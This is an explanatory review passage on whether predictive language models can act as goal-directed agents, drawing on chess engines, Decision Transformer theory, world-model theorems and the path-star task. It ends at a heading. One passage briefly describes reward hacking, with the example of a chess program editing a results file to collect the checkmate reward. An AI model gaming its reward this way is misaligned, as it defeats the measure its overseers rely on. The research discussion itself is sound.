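# Predictive and goal-directed language models: can a system be built to steer toward a specified end state?

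## Predicting text and pursuing an outcome

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. An agent is a system that repeatedly acts on a situation and observes the result. A goal-directed agent chooses its actions to bring about a goal and adjusts them when circumstances change. Developers now build agents by connecting a language model to a web browser or a code editor, giving it a task and letting it work through the steps. People disagree about whether such a system can steer toward a specified end state, partly because they mean different things by "having a goal".

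### How a language model learns to predict

In symbols, a language model is a conditional probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token xₜ given all the tokens before it. Training runs over existing text. At every position the training program takes the token that came next in the document and computes a loss:

loss = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is close to zero when the model assigns the true token a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. A model trained only in this way is called a base model.

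During training, the model always conditions on the true preceding tokens, even where its own guess would have been different. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose the text reads "The bishop takes the knight" and the model gives "rook" the highest probability after "takes the". This error increases the loss, but the next prediction still starts from "The bishop takes the knight". During generation, the program instead draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so any errors become part of the model's input.

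*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes training a model to predict the next token from using it to generate text. If each generated token is independently wrong with probability ε, a response of L tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)ᴸ. At ε = 0.01, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is about 0.87. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this arithmetic does not prove that predictors cannot plan, although people often cite it as proof. A model that predicts each step accurately may have learned a good plan and make errors only in carrying it out. A wrapper that checks for errors and backtracks could then correct them.

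The loss used to train a model to predict text has no term for the text's effects, so a job application letter is equally good training material whether or not its writer got the job.

### States, goals and values

An agent's objective refers to consequences. The usual formalism has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition probability p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In chess, the state is the arrangement of the pieces plus a few details such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. An action is a legal move, and the transition includes the opponent's reply. A goal state is one that counts as success. Many chess positions are checkmate, so the goal g is in general a set of states, g ⊆ S. *ViSA* (2026), a paper on goal-reaching by trial and reward, defines it this way.

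A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Every chess player, good or bad, has a policy, because the definition doesn't require a goal. A base model also has one, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) describes a goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g), which also takes the goal g as an input. A single system with such a policy could play for checkmate or for a draw, depending on g.

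The value function estimates how well things will go from a given state. Give the agent a reward of 1 if play ends in a goal state and 0 if it does not. The value of a state is the expected total reward from there onward, and because the total can only be 1 or 0, its expectation is simply the probability of success:

V(s, g) = P(play reaches g | start in s, follow π)

*A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) states this as a theorem for the best possible policy. From a position with value 0.6, the agent wins six games in ten. The action value Q(s, a, g) is the probability of success if the agent first takes action a.

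Many systems also multiply a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.61 of its full amount, so a discounted value depends on both how likely success is and how soon it comes. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes value being interpreted both as the expected number of steps to the goal and as a scaled probability of reaching it.

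### Two chess systems

The blog essay *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) compares two imaginary chess programs. The imitator learns from a database of grandmaster games and plays the move a grandmaster would probably play. The win-maximiser has explored every possible game and plays the move most likely to win. In the notation above, the imitator trains on the loss −log P(a | s) for recorded moves and plays the move with the largest P(a | s), while the win-maximiser plays the move with the largest Q(s, a, win).

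In an invented chess position, grandmasters choose a solid rook move 70 percent of the time and a strange pawn push 5 percent of the time, but the rook move wins 54 percent of games and the pawn push 61 percent. The program that imitates grandmasters plays the rook move, and the program that maximises wins plays the pawn push. Both receive a position, output one move and wait for the next position, so no one could tell them apart from the form of their output alone. McGoldrick argues that the same holds for language models, since "one token at a time" describes how the text comes out but not what determined it.

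Researchers have built programs similar to both of these. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one network design for two models. Maia-3 predicts the move a human of a given rating will play, and is right for 57.1 percent of test positions. Leela-CF plays to win, as part of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. Playing to win often leads to different moves from the ones humans choose. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) found that strong versions of Leela matched human moves at most 46 percent of the time, and one version matched 40 percent whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

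In real programs, though, the loss function alone does not determine whether a system is a predictor or an agent. Leela-CF also learned by prediction. Monroe and colleagues trained it on games that an earlier version of Leela had played against itself, to predict the moves that version's search chose. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the winning percentage that Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, assigns to each legal move, and then always played the move with the highest prediction. The network never received a reward for winning a game and ran no search during play, but it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. A system trained only to predict can therefore choose moves for their estimated consequences, if it predicts the right quantity and a rule picks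 the move with the highest prediction.

### Three separate questions

"Is this system pursuing a goal?" can mean at least three things. The training question is whether the training objective rewards outcomes. The computation question is whether the system works out which actions lead to the goal. The behaviour question is whether the system still reaches the goal after a disturbance. The answers can differ for the same system, as with an opening book, a printed table of good first moves. Its compilers may have selected every move for its results, but the book computes nothing, and it is useless once the game reaches a position it does not list.

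A base model is not trained to bring about a particular outcome. Developers can change that with an outcome reward, a training signal that depends on the end result. But the signal comes from some measure of success, and a model can score well on that measure without achieving what it was meant to stand for, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a chess program's reward depends on an entry in a results file, editing the file can bring the same reward as checkmate.

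Chess networks also provide evidence on the computation question. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's move-choosing network without its search. A simple classifier could identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92 percent accuracy, and altering the activations on that future move's target square had an unusually large effect on the network's current move. They used tactical puzzles selected to be hard without look-ahead, so the result does not extend to every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found traces of positions up to seven moves ahead, though this also varied considerably with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, habits absorbed from training,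 override look-ahead in a chess network, so a network that looks ahead may not choose its move on that basis.

Testing from behaviour whether a system pursues an outcome requires changing its circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports a test of this sort on a network trained to copy Stockfish's preferred moves in ordinary positions. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess. It fell to fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position but keeps the goal. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black must capture them all, it came last against an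 engine adapted for variants, although about 96 percent of its moves were legal.

The Chess960 results suggest that the network's strength depended partly on familiar positions, and that engines that search cope better with unfamiliar ones. On Lichess, however, its Chess960 rating was no worse than its standard one (1571 against 1550). Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human opponents also rely on memorised openings. Horde is a harder test because it changes the goal, and the network was a policy π(a | s), with no input g for specifying a new one. Ordinary Stockfish was built to pursue checkmate and cannot play Horde either, which shows that an engine can search hard for one goal without offering a way to specify another.

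### Predicting a person who has a goal

People write and act for reasons, and a good prediction of what they do next has to reflect those reasons. If a base model is given the first half of a negotiation transcript in which a skilled mediator is moving the parties toward a settlement, an accurate continuation will keep moving them toward one. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues more generally that a model that predicts text well comes to infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's likely author, and that those inferences shape what it generates.

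Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both. He trained a small language model on 10,000 articles with no author labels. A linear classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for authors of the first type, 89 percent of the propositions the model generated were ones those authors believe. The toy authors had beliefs but no goals, so for goals he relies on argument and partial evidence from larger models. He also denies that the model as a whole is an agent, because its output is consistent with one author's view only within a document and constantly contradicts itself across samples.

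Goal-directed behaviour that arises this way has the limits of the person predicted. Maia-2, a predecessor of Maia-3, takes a player's rating as input and reproduces that player's moves, including mistakes. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's activations. The classifiers were about 96 percent accurate at every rating. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, and the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. The activations therefore contained the information needed for the better moves, although this does not show that the original network had found those moves and discarded them,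 because the retraining supplied them as answers. A blunder was the correct output at low ratings because Maia-2's task was to predict the moves of weak players.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) holds all of Maia-3's parameters fixed, varies only the skill rating it receives as input, and finds that the model relies more on deeper layers as the imitated player gets stronger. Predicting a better planner's moves may take more computation, though using deeper layers is not the same as planning. Imitation also does not strictly limit a model to the skill of the players it learns from. Mészáros and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained on game records outplayed every player in them, partly because averaging over many players cancels their individual errors.

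### A present-day agent

Current agents combine these ingredients. Developers start from a base model and put it through post-training, which covers all later training, including imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the tokens from successful attempts more probable. (One school of thought regards the resulting assistant as a simulated character.) They then give the model tools and run it in a loop. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), on automated research in cosmology, writes each step as aₜ ~ π(· | G, T, Cₜ₋₁). The agent draws its next action from a policy that depends on the goal G, the available tools T and the context C accumulated so far. This is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal is stated in words. The loop can be simple. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*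 (2026), the model receives a structured description of a game world each turn and must return exactly one action. The prompt always tells it to change strategy if the last action failed, but whether it does so remains an open question.

### What different evidence can show

A developer's training records show how a model was trained, but they don't settle the other two questions. Small training experiments can tell us more, because an experimenter can train identical networks on different objectives and compare their behaviour, but the results may not hold for a model thousands of times larger. Proofs connect the questions for idealised systems, for instance by showing that a system would need a certain kind of internal knowledge to reach a certain level of success. Whether a given network meets the assumptions still has to be tested.

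To study how a model computes its output, researchers can train a classifier to detect whether its activations contain particular information. They can also alter the activations to test whether the output depends on that information. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such interventions to distinguish mechanisms that store a goal from the mere appearance of one.

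Formal planning problems, where a program can verify every plan, and behavioural tests of agents bear mainly on the behaviour question. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk through small text mazes to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. The agent picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were toward it. They caution that an agent can fail such tests because it lacks ability, in which case the failure is not evidence about its goal, and that an agent with a different goal could behave well when doing so served that goal. Scores that correct for ability address only the first problem.

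Systems built to reach specified goals show that some combination of parts can do so, but not which part did the planning. Records of agents doing real work include disturbances that no experimenter would think of, but they rarely include the controlled comparison needed to identify a cause.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In a chess position where every legal move wins, a random mover and a perfect player look alike, and the same behaviour fits both "win" and "win by a wide margin". Their objection is strongest when an observer is trying to infer an unknown goal. If the end state is specified beforehand, an observer can check whether the system reached it, and can pick starting points from which a system that wasn't steering toward it would fail to reach it.

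## What can be proved about predictors and agents

A model trained only to predict recorded behaviour can be used to choose actions if its training records include outcomes. Suppose every recorded game starts with a label, "won" or "lost". The model learns to use that label like any other token, so it learns p(a | s, R = 1), the probability of action a in state s among games that were won (R is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss). To use the model as an agent, a developer writes "won" at the start of a new game and plays the actions the model predicts.

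Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, the Decision Transformer, in 2021. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it generates actions in sequence based on the situation and the amount of reward still to come, which the user sets high. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which studies the method in general, reports that the system's designers got it to work in simple games and noticed that its performance varied with the reward they asked for.

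Bayes' rule shows what the conditioning does:

p(a | s, R = 1) = p(a | s) · p(R = 1 | s, a) / p(R = 1 | s)

An action becomes more probable if success followed it unusually often in the records. But that success rate depends on the people whose actions were recorded, who may have had information the model lacks or chosen their later actions less well than the model will. Douglas and colleagues show that either difference can lead the agent to choose badly, even if the model predicts its training data perfectly.

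### Actions mistaken for evidence

A hypothetical expert trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and the two are equally likely. She buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and always makes a profit. A model learns from records of her trades, which list what she did and what she earned but not the information she used to predict the stock's direction. Half the trades in these records are purchases, and every purchase made a profit.

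The model now trades on its own behalf. It buys half the time and sells half the time, just as she did, and after each trade it predicts a profit with certainty. It makes one only half the time. Write h for the hidden direction of the stock. The records and the model's own trades then give different answers to what looks like the same question:

- after the expert buys, P(profit) = Σₕ P(profit | buy, h) · P(h | expert buys) = 1
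- after the model buys, P(profit) = Σₕ P(profit | buy, h) · P(h) = 1/2

The model buys without seeing h, so its purchase, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of a coming rise. The model still predicts what follows as if the expert had made the purchase. Ortega and colleagues analysed this problem, called an auto-suggestive delusion, in 2021. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so once the name is in the text, the model goes on to write as though Maxwell were the author.

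Training the model on its own trades and their real results removes the delusion. In the new records, purchases are unrelated to the hidden direction and only half of them make money, so the model learns to predict a profit with probability 1/2. This requires real feedback and a hidden direction that is drawn afresh each time. The training gives the model no new information about which way the market will move, so the more accurate expectation helps only if the agent can act on it, for example by trying again.

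The padlock experiment in the same paper is such a case. The lock has 15 switches, and each move flips one of them. The first ten digits of the code never change, but the last five differ from game to game. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on games by experts who knew the whole code and needed at most 15 moves. In those games, the lock was open once the expert had flipped the last switches, so the model predicted success after flipping them itself, when it should have expected to work through many combinations. They measured the gap between the model's predicted chance of an open lock and the true chance using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. Fine-tuning the model on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, reduced the gap from 1.39 to 0.18.

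The fine-tuned model had a far better estimate of whether the lock was open, but its rate of opening the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. Learning from the experts had still helped, since a model trained from scratch on random play opened the lock in 0.05 percent of games.

### Planning for someone else's mistakes

The other failure can occur without hidden information. In the three-card game of Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds score 1. If the first card is a heart, the player scores 1 with probability 1/2, whatever they choose later. Every other sequence scores 0. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

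The training data come from players who choose at random. A random player who opens with a diamond wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which has probability 1/4. One who opens with a heart wins with probability 1/2. Since both openings are equally common, the wins divide like this:

- diamond first and a win: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8
- heart first and a win: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

So (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3 of all wins began with a diamond. A perfect predictor conditioned on winning therefore opens with a diamond a third of the time, less often than the random players did. When it does, it always plays diamonds in both later rounds, because every winning game that began with a diamond continued that way. It could win every game by opening with a diamond, but it usually doesn't, because most random players who opened with one went on to lose.

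Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence: the agent chooses its present action as if a less competent player were going to choose the later ones. Their measure of it is

κ(π) = Σₛ KL( p_π(a | s, R = 1) ‖ π(a | s) )

which compares the policy with the same policy conditioned on success, and adds up the differences over all states. When κ is zero, conditioning on success changes nothing.

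Suppose the conditioned model plays many games and is then trained on the ones it wins. It opens with a diamond in 1/3 of its games and wins all of them, and it opens with a heart in the other 2/3 and wins half of them. Diamond wins (1/3 × 1) and heart wins (2/3 × 1/2) are therefore equally common, so the retrained model opens with a diamond half the time. Repeating the step gives the rest of the table.

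| Policy | Opens with a diamond | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once on its own wins | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

From the second row on, the odds of a diamond against a heart double with each retraining, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1.

The failure grows quickly with the length of the plan. In a ten-card version of the game, by the same arithmetic, the first conditioned model opens with a diamond once in 257 games, and it takes eight retrainings to raise that to one half. The conditioned model does better when the data include better players. In the three-card game, it opens with a diamond 49 percent of the time if a tenth of the recorded players always play diamonds, and 82 percent of the time if half of them do. A language model whose context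 makes clear that an expert is at work is in something like the second case. Douglas and colleagues expect the problem to persist on tasks where no prompt can single out competent agents.

### Success by luck

Poor later play explains only the first conditioned policy in the table. After that, the model plays every diamond opening perfectly, but hearts remain in the data because half of the games that open with one are still won. Conditioning on success keeps every action that ever succeeded, in proportion to how often it succeeded.

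In a single decision with no later moves, 90 out of 100 people bet on a coin that pays half the time, and 10 take a safe option that always pays. There are 55 winners, and 45 of them gambled. A model conditioned on winning will gamble 82 percent of the time and win only 59 percent of its games, though it could win all of them by always taking the safe option. If each option either always paid or never did, one round of conditioning would eliminate the bad options, but a bad option that sometimes pays can survive it.

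Retraining on successes corrects this too, as long as "success" is defined correctly. In the coin example, the odds of the safe option double each time, and it becomes the more likely choice at the fourth round of conditioning. But a system like the Decision Transformer conditions on an amount of reward. Suppose a safe option pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Only the gamble has ever paid 10, so a model asked for 10 always gambles, and it earns 1 on average. Retraining it on the runs that returned 10 reinforces the gamble, because gambling is the best way to get exactly 10. The mistake is setting the luckiest recorded outcome as the goal.

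### The convergence result

Douglas and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no measure of success, repeated conditioning and retraining leads to an optimal policy. Let π₀ be the policy in the original data and πₖ the policy after k rounds. Then for some optimal policy π*,

KL( π* ‖ πₖ ) → 0 as k → ∞

and the incoherence κ(πₖ) also goes to zero. For a single decision the proof takes one line. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its success rate, so πₖ(a) is proportional to π₀(a) · p(R = 1 | a)ᵏ, and the action with the highest success rate takes over. Longer games work backwards from the end. The last moves improve regardless of how the game began, and once they are good, the success rates of earlier moves reflect good later play. If several actions are equally good, they keep the relative frequencies they had in the data.

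The theorem assumes a finite set of states and actions, a fixed starting state, a fixed number of steps, and a reward that depends only on the final state and action. The original policy must give every action some probability in every state. An action that starts at probability zero stays at zero, because zero times any success rate is zero. The theorem also treats each round of conditioning as exact, as if the model trained on unlimited games and learned them perfectly. That is a demanding assumption for long plans. In a twenty-card version of the game above, about one winning game in 262,000 begins with a diamond, so a sample of 10,000 wins would probably contain none, and retraining could permanently lose the best strategy.

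The theorem also does not guarantee fast progress. If one action succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent, and the data initially contain both equally, the better action's share takes 20 rounds to reach 91 percent.

To test the idea, Douglas and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, had it play against an opponent that moved at random, and twice fine-tuned it on 10,000 of its own games. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth 1/2, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. When moving second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there, although it had moved first in all the fine-tuning games. Its measured incoherence when moving first fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This rise does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees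 coherence only in the limit. The experiment therefore supports the claim that retraining improves play, but gives little support to the proposed reason.

Neither failure comes from inaccurate prediction, so a larger model or more data of the same kind would not fix them. Training on data that shows the real consequences of the model's own actions does help, and reinforcement learning on a language model's own outputs supplies such data at scale. Douglas and colleagues tested only small models on toy games and left full-scale language models to later work. They also suggest that a developer might keep the failures on purpose to limit what a simulated agent can do.

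### From a capable agent to a world model

In the reverse direction, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, within a certain class, an agent that can reach many different goals must have learned to predict its environment. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and reacting without any internal copy of it. The proof rules this out for agents in that class.

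The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the true state and has a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. The simplest goals ask for a condition to hold now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals put these in sequence as sub-goals, or join such sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to complete a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

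For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success need only be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, if the best policy reaches a goal 80 percent of the time, the agent must reach it at least 72 percent of the time. This condition assumes nothing about the agent's design, training or rationality.

A world model here means an estimate of every transition probability. Write P for the true transition probability p(s′ | s, a) and P̂ for the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy fully determines an estimate with

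|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. Greater depth can make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate, but on goals of depth 1,001, gives an error of at most 0.071. For a rare event with P = 0.001, even a perfect agent at depth 1,001 has an error bound of 0.0014. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not represent the event as possible.

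### How to extract the model

The proof of the theorem is a procedure for reading P off the agent's choices. An experimenter who wants to know how often action a in state s leads to s′ gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- take action a first, then try the transition n times and have it succeed at most k times
- take action b first, then try the transition n times and have it succeed more than k times

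The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. It can then take as long as it needs to return to s between attempts, so its chance of success depends only on P. By choosing between a and b, the agent is in effect betting on whether the transition will succeed more than k times.

The experimenter repeats the question for each k from 0 upward and notes where the agent switches sides. If P is 0.3 and there are ten attempts, the chance of at most two successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than k" up to k = 2 and on "at most k" from k = 3, and dividing 3 by 10 recovers 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.2 must switch at the same place, because the wrong bet at k = 2 would put its chance of winning more than a fifth below the best possible. An agent with δ = 0.4 could make that mistake, and the estimate might then be 0.2. More attempts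 give a finer scale, which is why deeper goals produce a more accurate model.

The experimenter never looks inside the agent and needs no record of what happens after the first action. The proof uses far fewer goals than the theorem's wording suggests, about n for each transition.

These goals force the agent to commit before it has tried anything, which matters for Brooks's side of the argument. An agent that could first spend a hundred steps experimenting might do well without knowing P in advance, since it would learn P along the way. Richens and colleagues accept that some learning while acting is unavoidable wherever a good model can't be learned beforehand. So the theorem rules out general competence at the first attempt without a world model, but it doesn't rule out an agent that starts without one and learns as it acts.

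Agents with one-step goals need no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for goals that must come true immediately after the first action gives no information about the value of any transition probability. To bring about s′ in one step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce it. If there are two actions, the first is the better choice whether their chances of success are 60 and 50 percent or 99 and 1 percent.

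They also tested the extraction where the theorem's premise fails. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents on varying amounts of random experience. Every agent failed some goals completely at every depth tested, so δ was 1 and the bound gave no guarantee. The extracted transition probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and the error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall was at most 4 percent. Good average performance seems to be enough for the extraction to work in practice, at least in an environment this small.

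### Randomness and hidden states

Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half the best success rate, and its choices carry no information. Below the limit, an agent that chooses at random must still choose the better bet more often whenever the difference is large, and the experimenter can find where its preference reverses. The guarantee is weaker than before. In the earlier example with P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the error bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

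Cifuentes also simplifies the goals, so that deterministic agents need only choose between outcomes such as "one success" and "two failures in a row". If an agent prefers the single success, then P, the probability of success, is at least (1 − P)², which means P is at least 0.38. Varying the numbers of successes and failures narrows the range, with an error that shrinks as log n / n.

Cifuentes also shows that the theorem still holds when the agent sees only partial observations, even if every state looks the same to it. The agent can satisfy the extraction goals by choosing its first action well and then moving at random, because random movement eventually makes all the required attempts. It may never be able to tell that it has reached the goal. But it has to know P to choose the right first action, because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred to observations instead, Cifuentes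 points out, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal and know nothing about the world. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem fail.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) works with observable goals. At some point in its history, the agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will produce a given observation. An agent with low average regret (a small average shortfall from the best success rate) must usually bet correctly except on near coin-flips. If the observation has probability 0.8, betting the wrong way a tenth of the time lowers the success rate from 0.8 to 0.74, a shortfall of 7.5 percent. The bets show which outcome the agent expects, but not how strongly. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which the same bets are always optimal. The probabilities can be recovered if the agent must also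 choose between the observation and a lottery with known odds. Offered a lottery with an 80 percent chance of success, an agent that expects the observation with probability 0.7 would take the lottery, while one that expects it with probability 0.9 would choose the observation.

He also derives a requirement on memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the left-hand door leads out of one with probability 0.8 and out of the other with probability 0.2. An agent that doesn't remember how it arrived must bet the same way in both, and it will do badly in one. To achieve low regret over such pairs, the agent's memory must distinguish them. This requirement applies only to distinctions that the tasks test.

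In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to requiring one failure rate for all goals. They prove that for any failure rate δ below 1, a suboptimal deterministic policy that looks only at the current state and goal will exceed δ on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that loses a tenth of its best possible chance of success each time it meets a certain sub-goal retains about 12 percent of that chance after meeting it 20 times. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds at any fixed depth, but this result undercuts the idea of fixing δ and letting the depth grow until the world model is perfect, at least for agents without memory.

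Real agents tend to know some parts of their environment well and others badly, and much of what they don't know never matters. A shopping agent has to understand the checkout form but can be wrong about pages it never visits. Lu and colleagues therefore bound the error for one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The second term does not shrink as n grows. At δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, it allows an error of 0.03 at any depth. The certification procedure also takes the true value of P as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a transition that someone has already measured but cannot discover an unknown one.

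### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table illustrates the difference. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions, so extracting the model with 50 attempts per transition takes about 100,000 questions. An experimenter could recover an accurate world model from a table that lists the right first action for every question and directions for getting from any state to any other, even though the table, like an opening book in chess, computes nothing. Whoever compiled the table would have needed to know the transition probabilities. A table covering every possible goal would be impractically large, since by Cifuentes's count the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a general agent must have some more compact method. The theorem does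 not establish whether that method involves search.

The extraction can also miss knowledge. An agent might predict its environment well but plan badly, and its choices would then give a poor estimate of what it knows. Studies of a model's activations could still find knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour.

The theorem's contrapositive is more useful. If the probabilities extracted from an agent's choices at depth 101 are wrong by 0.2, the agent must have a failure rate of at least 10 percent on at least one of the goals in question. An evaluator could establish this from the agent's first actions alone, without waiting for it to fail at a long task.

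These results don't show that a good predictor is an agent. The rules of chess specify exactly how each move changes the board, but not which move to make. An accurate world model can in principle be used to derive a good policy for any goal, but something has to take the goal and compute the actions, as systems that plan explicitly with a world model do.

A predictor may also have learned the wrong kind of prediction. The world model that Richens and colleagues recover gives the probability of each result if the agent itself takes an action. The stock-trading model predicted its training data perfectly, but it had learned the probability of each result given that an expert had taken the action. For buying, that probability was 1, whereas it was 1/2 if the model itself bought. A base model learns from records of other people's actions. Where those people knew more than they wrote down, the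 model can predict their results accurately and still be wrong about what would happen if it acted.

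## Small models trained to find a path

The proofs of Douglas and colleagues assume a model that predicts its training data perfectly, but next-token training does not always produce one. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small puzzle, the path-star task, on which next-token training fails even when the test problems have the same form as the training problems. Because experimenters can control every detail of the data and the objective, the task has become a standard way to study whether next-token training can teach a model to look ahead, meaning to work out a later token before writing an earlier one.

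### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node in the middle and several arms that lead away from it and never meet. In G(d, l), d is the number of arms and l is the number of nodes in each arm, including the start node. Each node has a random number as its label. The prompt lists all the connections between nodes in random order, then gives the start node and the end node of one arm. The model must write the path between them.

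In an example G(5, 5) graph with start 4 and goal 15, one arm runs 4 → 8 → 27 → 61 → 15, and four other arms leave node 4. The prompt contains 20 connections, such as "27 61" and "4 8", and the correct answer is "4 8 27 61 15". The path is easy to find by working backwards. The only connection into 15 comes from 61, the only one into 61 comes from 27, and the only one into 27 comes from 8. Three lookups therefore show that the first step is 8.

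During training, teacher forcing supplies the true beginning of the answer at every position:

- Given the prompt, the model predicts 4 by copying the start node.
- Given "4", it must predict 8. Five connections leave node 4, so it has to work out which arm ends at 15.
- Given "4 8", it predicts 27 by finding the only connection that leaves 8.
- Given "4 8 27", it predicts 61 in the same way.
- Given "4 8 27 61", it predicts 15 in the same way.

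The lookup in the last three predictions needs no information about the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Suppose a model has learned this shortcut and spreads its probability evenly over the five possible first steps. Its loss on the token 8 is ln 5, about 1.61 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and its loss on the other four tokens is zero:

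average loss = (0 + 1.61 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 ≈ 0.32 nats per token

With teacher forcing, it gets 84 percent of tokens right on average. When it has to write the whole path itself, it reaches the goal 1 time in 5, the same rate as if the prompt had not named a goal. Longer paths make the failure even harder to see in the average. On a graph with two arms and 20-node paths, the same strategy has an average loss of only 0.035 but still takes the wrong arm half the time.

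### Isolating the cause

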